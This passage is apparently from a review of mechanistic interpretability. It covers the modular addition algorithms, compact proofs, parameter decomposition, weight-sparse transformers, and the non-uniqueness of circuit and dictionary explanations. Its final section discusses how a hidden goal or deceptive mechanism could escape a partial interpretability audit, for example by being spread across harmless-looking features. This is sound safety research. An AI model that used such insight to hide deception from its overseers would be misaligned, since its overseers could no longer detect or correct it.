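The clearest success with global weights is in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and for "7 plus 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5, while other features estimated the rough size of the answer. For 36 + 59, the last digit and the rough size combine to give 95.

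When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled some of these features at first, when they were working only from ordinary text. For addition, they could correct the labels by checking every possible input.

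## Has any model been described completely?

Nobody has completely described a language model that writes ordinary text. The closest case is a one-layer network that does one kind of addition, and even the best-known account of that network left a step unexplained. Researchers have explained a smaller share of what larger models do.

### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to have fully reverse engineered the algorithm that small transformers had learned for modular addition. This is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 7 = 4. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the models had one layer and used 113 numbers instead of 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check every one.

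The algorithm treats numbers as angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210 degrees. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. It then combines the two angles, x and y, using the standard identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives (−0.5, 0.87), the position at 120 degrees, which belongs to 4. Finally, the network scores each possible answer. If z is the answer's angle, the score is

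cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The correct answer, 4, scores 1. The answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers the steps are much smaller, and the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by doing the same calculation with several step sizes and adding the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second calculation could use steps of 150 degrees. The correct answer's scores would then total 2, and no other answer would total more than 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight step sizes in each network.

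Nanda and colleagues found the wave patterns in both the weights and the activations, and confirmed the algorithm by removing particular waves and observing the effect. They also used the algorithm to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts answering new questions correctly. They measured the parts of the algorithm during training and showed that it formed gradually, before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed the components that stored the memorised examples.

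### What the account left out

The identities multiply cosines and sines, but the neurons in this network's MLP can only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the MLP gets from its inputs to the right scores. It describes this step as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding the areas of many thin strips.

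Adding the waves for two numbers gives a wave at their average angle, which is half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double that angle. If θ is the average angle, a neuron with offset φ can compute ReLU(cos(θ − φ)). Weighting each neuron's output by cos(2φ) and summing over many evenly spaced offsets gives almost exactly a fixed multiple of cos(2θ). This sum approximates the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one strip of that area, so looking at neurons one at a time doesn't reveal what they do together.

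Other corrections concern how widely the account applies. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks with a different kind of attention could learn another method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock". *Modular addition without black-boxes* considers their evidence too weak to show that trained networks follow the proposed formulas. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention may not use the trigonometric identities at all.

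Modular multiplication had seemed much messier, because the networks appeared to use every possible speed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong units and rewrites each number as a power of a fixed base, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In these units the network uses only a few speeds, and its neurons fall into clear groups. Researchers found the structure because they already knew the relevant mathematics, and nobody has a similar theory of everything a language model does.

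### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can fit all the experiments and still miss something. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations more strictly by using them to prove that a model has at least a certain accuracy.

Their models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in a sequence with 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. The 151 models they trained were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

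A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 17 million sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works, and it quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer or the vocabulary grows.

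Knowing how the model works makes it possible to check fewer cases. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that the model gets the sequence 10, 40, 25, 30 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 10, 40, 10, 30 and 25, 40, 25, 30. The simpler sequences have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and at most one other value. There are only about 90,000 combinations of largest, last and other number. If the model fails on any of the simpler sequences, the proof counts the original as an error, even if the model gets it right.

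Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they replace all sufficiently small numbers with whichever one would hurt the model's performance most, because small numbers should get little attention if the explanation is right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
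| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking a shared cause | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle quantities that depend on the same thing. Suppose one term in a score is −10 in case 1 and 0 in case 2, while another is 10 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. Their sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst value of each term separately would combine −10 from case 1 with 0 from case 2, and would show only that the sum is at least −10. Knowing which terms vary together roughly doubled the accuracy the researchers could prove.

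### Why unexplained noise weakens the proof

The models' actual accuracy was the same for every proof, so a low bound reflects what the proof had to assume about the unexplained parts. Experiments usually replace such parts with their average, whereas a proof must assume they take the values that reduce accuracy the most.

Small unexplained effects can therefore matter a lot. If 100 of them each move a score up or down by 1 at random, the total is typically around 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all point the same way. In these models, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" was about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the attention scores. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind those scores separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger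 than the real one, so the resulting bound was useless.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, a description could be right about everything that matters and still not support a proof. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead. Nobody worked out how the head's matrices copy 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, so the researchers couldn't shorten that part of the calculation in the existing proofs.

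The method has been more useful for comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn operations similar to modular addition, and converts competing explanations of them into proofs. Its own explanation gave higher bounds with less computation, and it argues that earlier ones did not fully explain the networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a different approach on vision models, using automatic verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. The guarantees do not cover every input the model might receive.

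### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing language model into simple components that add up to the original weights. Researchers hope that only a few of these components matter for any given text.

Suppose a weight matrix turns the input (x, y) into (2x, 3y). One component takes x and outputs (2x, 0), and another takes y and outputs (0, 3y). The sum of their outputs is the matrix's output. For the input (5, 0), the second component outputs (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the result. A real matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate operations on features in superposition.

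The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025 and worked only on tiny networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called it impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings. Their replacement removed components at random to find which were needed. It worked on slightly larger models and was better at recovering mechanisms the researchers had built into test networks.

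In April 2026, researchers mainly at the company Goodfire extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + leftover

Each component reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The leftover makes the sum exact. A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A component with g = 1 must stay, while one with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

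- the change in the model's output when an adversary, an algorithm searching for the most damaging choice, removes unimportant components
- the change in output when random amounts of them are removed
- the total importance of all components, so that few are needed
- a penalty on components that are important for many texts, which encourages splitting those that do several jobs
- the size of the leftover

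The first two terms require that unimportant components can be removed in any combination. If component A adds 5 to a score and B subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Without this rule, a decomposition could use a separate component for every training text and reproduce all the outputs without describing how the model works. The rule should also let explanations be combined, so that if one set of components explains text 1 and another explains text 2, a model with both sets still handles both texts.

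### What remains after the decomposition

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The team decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of the weights. They found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token.

The table shows the loss on new text when the researchers ran the model with the leftover removed. The last column shows how far through its original training the model had the same loss.

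| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the components together are nearly equivalent to the model. The 205 selected for each token are much less accurate, but they compare reasonably well with the 2024 dictionary for GPT-4, which reduced that model to 10% by replacing a single layer.

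The adversary can do far more damage by searching for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components to remove. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. At 40, the altered model gave almost no probability to the tokens the original favoured. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this vulnerability a shortcoming, but they don't want perfect resistance either, because an adversary can line up many tiny, meaningless interactions, much the same problem that weakened the proofs of accuracy. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

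A less strict test can produce a misleading explanation. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Using only the importance values, without an adversary, the researchers found six components that predict "her" with a probability of 0.90. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb "lost". This explanation is simple but inaccurate, because the six components predict "her" more strongly than the full model does. When the researchers also tested the explanation against an adversary, it needed 150 components, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.44.

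The components have some advantages over dictionary features. When the team allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoder features kept splitting. The components also cover attention. A single pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, which would be hard to see by studying one head at a time. But the researchers traced only a handful of behaviours. Their graphs show how strongly components influence one another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graphs alone.

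### A version for larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the Goodfire method on single matrices from larger models and got poor results. They gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Goodfire's method | Cao and colleagues' method |
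|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Their own method ties each component to a feature in the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's. In Qwen3-8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random components.

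The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and it covers one matrix per model. Cao and colleagues also left out the training terms that require components to be removable in any combination, because those terms had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components are easier to understand, but there is less reason to expect that explanations of different texts can be combined.

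Researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used them to re-examine the Mary-and-John circuit. They found components that detect the repeated name and others that steer attention away from it, and removing one pair from the weights largely eliminated that steering. But one component represented "the token after a name" where the known mechanism needs "the token after John", and the team only partly understood several others.

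### Models with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a model that is easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

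The models learned to write Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the correct answer with a typical probability of about 86% when everything else was replaced with its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

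The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Removing this circuit severely harms the model's performance on the task.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which falls to 0.05 if a longer list brings the total to 40 tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models with similar abilities made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

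Even these explanations are incomplete outside their tasks. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use. The bracket circuit's six main parts have 283 connections, and another 59 parts that the simplified explanation omits add 1,217 more. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explaining each one by hand took about a day.

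*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is a more promising basis for a complete description, because researchers could in principle go through all the weights without first listing every task.

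### The cost of zeros, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but doubt that these models can ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

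To explain an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that convert activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran inputs through part of one model and then the rest of the other, and trained the sparse model to keep the final output the same.

They tested this on two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they changed the activation that represents a double quotation mark to resemble the one for a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the ordinary model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but by less. These results show that some features correspond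 across the bridge, but they don't yet show that the sparse circuits explain how the ordinary model computes its answers.

### Could any of this reach a frontier model?

| Approach | Largest model | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for modular addition | One layer | All 12,769 questions |
| Compact proofs | One layer, about 8,300 weights | All 17 million sequences, with a proven accuracy of 70% to 95% from the shorter proofs |
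| Parameter decomposition | 67 million weights (one matrix at a time in models of up to 8 billion) | About 28 million of the 67 million weights decomposed, and only a few behaviours traced |
| Weight-sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for 20 choices in Python, three of them explained by hand |

The first two approaches depend on knowing every possible input and the right answer to each, but general text has too many possible inputs, and most have no single correct continuation. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 16 billion prompts of just two tokens. A proof could instead cover a narrower property, but someone would have to define that property formally, and unexplained errors would have many more chances to combine in a model with dozens of layers.

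OpenAI's researchers consider it infeasible to use sparse models to fully interpret frontier models. They propose building sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model, to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in larger models. They also suggest using a bridge to study a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

Parameter decomposition is the most direct route to a complete description, because it works on the original weights and doesn't need a list of tasks. But Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 6,000 times as many weights as the largest language model Goodfire has decomposed. Results from Gemma and Qwen suggest that more computation alone may not be enough. The original method produced almost nothing interpretable on those models, and the version that did better omitted the strictest test.

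## Is there one correct description, and how could it be checked?

If two descriptions of the same model pass all six of the earlier tests but disagree with each other, we can't use the tests to decide which one to believe. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under given assumptions, enough data would settle its value. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that can meet the standards researchers set. In networks small enough for researchers to check a great many candidate explanations, more than one usually meets the standards.

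### Two rules that fit the same activations

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is XOR, short for "exclusive or". On the way, the network computes two numbers. The first, u, is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second, v, is 1 if both are. We have measured u and v perfectly and want to know how the network gets from them to the output. Two rules fit:

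- Rule 1: output 1 if u is 1 and v is 0
- Rule 2: output 1 if u and v differ

| Inputs | u | v | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rules agree on every possible input, and most interventions don't distinguish them either. We can flip either u or v in each of the first three rows, which gives six interventions. Four of these produce another of the first three rows, where the rules agree. The other two, flipping v when both inputs are 0 and flipping u when both are 1, produce the last row, where the rules disagree. If we tried only the first four, both rules would predict every result correctly.

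No input produces the last row, because if both inputs are 1, then at least one of them is. The two rules therefore predict the network's behavior equally well in normal use. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to know how the network works or plans to alter it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on XOR and similar functions, then counted the explanations that met the field's standards. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

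They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 ways on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR. For each one, they searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithm's intermediate values. A match was perfect if copying those neurons' activations from one input to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

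The first total probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a perfect circuit with an irrelevant connection added counts as another perfect circuit. The second result is harder to dismiss because the two algorithms have different intermediate steps and both passed a test based on interventions.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, none had exactly one labelled circuit, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

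Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same weights, also have fewer explanations. But nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how many competing explanations there are. The available evidence isn't encouraging. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of neurons for the same task, only 16% of the neurons in either circuit were in both.

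### Dictionaries that depend on a random start

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training with random weights, which depend on a setting called the seed. If SAEs discover the features that a model really uses, SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had a dictionary of about 33,000 entries for the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

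Only 42% of the entries were shared, and the figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

The unshared entries were harder to explain on average, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the other SAE might not have found the country-name entry.

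Bigger dictionaries shared fewer entries, and dictionaries trained for longer shared more. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those trained with TopK, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of entries were shared. Agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is right, because a method can produce the same error every time. Agreement can also result from how the SAEs were initialised. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may partly explain similarities between those dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

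### Dictionaries that depend on their size

A dictionary's size affects which features it contains as well as how many. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical list of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose features can't be divided further.

One test of completeness moves entries from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations better, the added entry must have contained information it lacked. The two smallest SAEs tested on GPT-2 small had 768 and 1,536 entries. Of the larger one's entries, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". When that entry was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 the rest of the time.

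Other entries in the larger dictionaries were new combinations of old ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, can describe it with one. The second dictionary scores better under the sparsity rule because it uses fewer entries at a time, although it contains no more information.

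Leask and colleagues tested how common this is by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on activations. The second SAE had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

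The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something they leave out. We can't tell from the activations alone whether "blue square" is one feature or two, since both dictionaries rebuild the same vector. Looking at later layers might help. If some part of the model responds to blue squares but not to other blue things or other squares, the model is using the combination as a unit.

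### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A useful control for a method that produces convincing results is to run it where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text, and then trained SAEs on them.

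The team sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model explain them. They then tested whether the explanations helped it recognise the tokens that activated each entry. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both versions similarly well. In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, which broke the link between tokens and activations. Explanations then scored close to chance, so the scores do depend on that link.

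SAEs trained on random networks may be finding structure in the text itself. A random network still gives the word "serendipitous" much the same starting vector each time, and later layers may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. The SAE entries for random networks tended to respond to just one or a few different tokens, while entries from later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. The usual scores for labels and reconstruction can miss this difference, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower.

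### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interventions are supposed to be more reliable evidence than labels. Under causal abstraction, which makes this idea precise, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested a simple algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. To check whether a model implements it, researchers:

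1. run the model on a sentence and use the map to convert an activation into new coordinates
2. replace some of those coordinates with the values from a second sentence
3. convert the result back into an activation and let the model finish
4. check whether the model gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same exchange.

The share of exchanges that come out right is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the map to make it as high as possible.

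Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for practically any algorithm and any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer gives every input a different activation and can still lead to every output, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. The injectivity result supports the second assumption. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies each input from its activation, assigns whatever value the algorithm needs, and after an exchange selects an activation that leads to the required answer.

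The same thing happened in experiments, even where the network couldn't do the task. A flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a flexible enough map gave a nearly perfect fit throughout training.

If the map can only rotate or reflect the activation space, its accuracy follows the model's ability much more closely. But this restriction assumes that features are directions, and some appear to be curved. A simple map could therefore miss an algorithm that the model uses, while a complicated one could find an algorithm that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated the map should be. Even the simple maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have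 learned part of the answer themselves.

### Are the rivals just different coordinates?

One answer is that several descriptions can be correct at once. A surveyor can give the position of a house in metres north and east or as a distance and a bearing, and both are correct. Méloux and colleagues mention the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

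Something similar could explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional part of its activation space, and one SAE describes that part with three perpendicular directions. A second SAE could use three other perpendicular directions, none with a cosine above 0.67 with any of the first three. Both SAEs can rebuild every point if strengths can be negative, but they would have no features in common under the test with a threshold of 0.7.

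Evidence suggests that real dictionaries behave like this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in another training run. The features that reappeared accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs but that each SAE divided into features differently.

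This makes the seed results less worrying for measuring how much of the state a dictionary covers. It helps less with reading the labels, because a dictionary either has an entry for Supreme Court citations or doesn't. The reply also fails for the two XOR rules, because they predict different outputs for the same intervention, and a change of coordinates would leave every prediction the same.

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as people can use it to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier dispute in which Makelov and others warned that an intervention can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and others answered that people could still use the explanations to predict and change the model's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they wanted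 different things from an explanation. Barez and colleagues list how interpretation relates to truth among the field's open problems.

### Testing rivals on new cases

Researchers can compare two descriptions by testing a case where their predictions differ. For the XOR network, they would set u to 0 and v to 1 and read the output. In larger models, such a case is hard to find because the number of possible interventions is enormous.

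Testing a map on new inputs can also show that it works like a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did well on new sentences, but failed when the sentences contained names absent from training. A map that had found how the model represents the order of the names should have worked for any names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that such tests should have a central role, although more than one explanation could pass them.

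### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a system whose contents they know and then checking whether a method finds them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this for SAEs with artificial activations. In the standard version, each activation is a sum of features from a known list of 16,384 directions. As in language, some features tend to occur together and some are special cases of others.

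*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to score an SAE on this data. The first pairs the learned directions with the planted ones and averages their cosines. If the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the SAE learns (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the best pairing gives cosines of 0.8 and 1, for a score of 0.9. The second checks whether an entry is active when its feature is present. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and an entry is active in 50, of which 40 are correct. The entry is correct in 80% of the cases where it is active but finds only 40% of the cases where the feature is present, which gives a combined score (F1) of 0.53. Researchers can then check whether the scores they use on real models, which have no list of true features, rise and fall with these two scores.

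How well an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether its dictionary is correct. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, Matching Pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping directions, without learning the planted features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in activations built from 3,200 planted features, but recovered only about 9% of the features. An SAE on a real model could therefore explain 70% of the variance and still have a largely wrong dictionary.

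For circuits, researchers start with a short program, which a tool called Tracr converts into a transformer that carries out its steps. The weights look nothing like those of a trained model, so InterpBench, a collection of test models, uses more natural-looking transformers trained to match the Tracr ones. Swapping the activations of one part must have the same effect as swapping those of the corresponding part in the Tracr model, and training penalises any influence from parts outside the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 such transformers, with 163 labelled parts, to test whether AI agents can work out what each part does.

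Planting a circuit often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the collection, but 21 of the trained transformers didn't reproduce their program's behaviour. Another program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable. The benchmark may therefore favour computations that are easy to plant.

If a method fails to recover planted contents, researchers can't attribute the failure to not knowing what the model contains. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on a real language model. The artificial activations are sums of directions because their designers built them that way, so they can't show whether a language model's activations are too. Training also discourages the test transformers from using anything outside the planted circuit, whereas GPT-2 small had backup heads that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. A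 planted program also may not be the only description that fits the finished network, as the XOR experiments showed.

Researchers can also plant one known item in an ordinary language model, as Anthropic did when it trained Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. This test is more realistic because the rest of the model is natural. But it can only check whether a method finds the planted item, not whether the rest of the description is correct.

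## Does AI safety need a complete description?

Researchers can find a fault in a model without describing the rest of it, but to show that it has no hidden goal, they would have to know that they hadn't overlooked one. Much of the dispute about whether safety requires a complete description stems from this difference. Supporters of ambitious interpretability think safety will eventually depend on ruling out faults such as hidden goals. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability doubt that anyone can do this for a large model, and prefer tools that already help with specific problems.

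### Showing that nothing is there

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that searches 30% of a model's computation for deception and finds none. The deception could still be in the other 70%. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model contained a deceptive mechanism. Suppose also that the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would recognise it on sight. If the team searches a share c of the computation and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

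0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9)

Searching 30% of the computation lowers the chance from 10% to 7.2%, searching 90% lowers it to 1.1%, and searching 99% lowers it to 0.1%. A partial search therefore helps, but a team that wants to be very confident has to search nearly all of it.

Both assumptions are generous, and nobody can measure c. A dictionary that explains 70% of the variance in one layer hasn't covered 70% of the computation. Recognising the mechanism is also difficult. In a second example from Barez and colleagues, a team checks the 1,000 dictionary entries that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. None causes deception, so the team concludes that the model is safer. But entries with harmless-looking labels could still contribute to deception.

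One proposal is to list every feature in a model and check the whole list. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a published conversation, calls this enumerative safety. It includes the objections that the procedure is poorly specified and that deception may be spread so widely that no single part of the model is deceptive. For instance, a model could have ordinary features for "the user believes this", "this is false" and "agree with the user". Each would look harmless in a list, and only their combination would be deceptive. The list would therefore also need to explain how the features interact.

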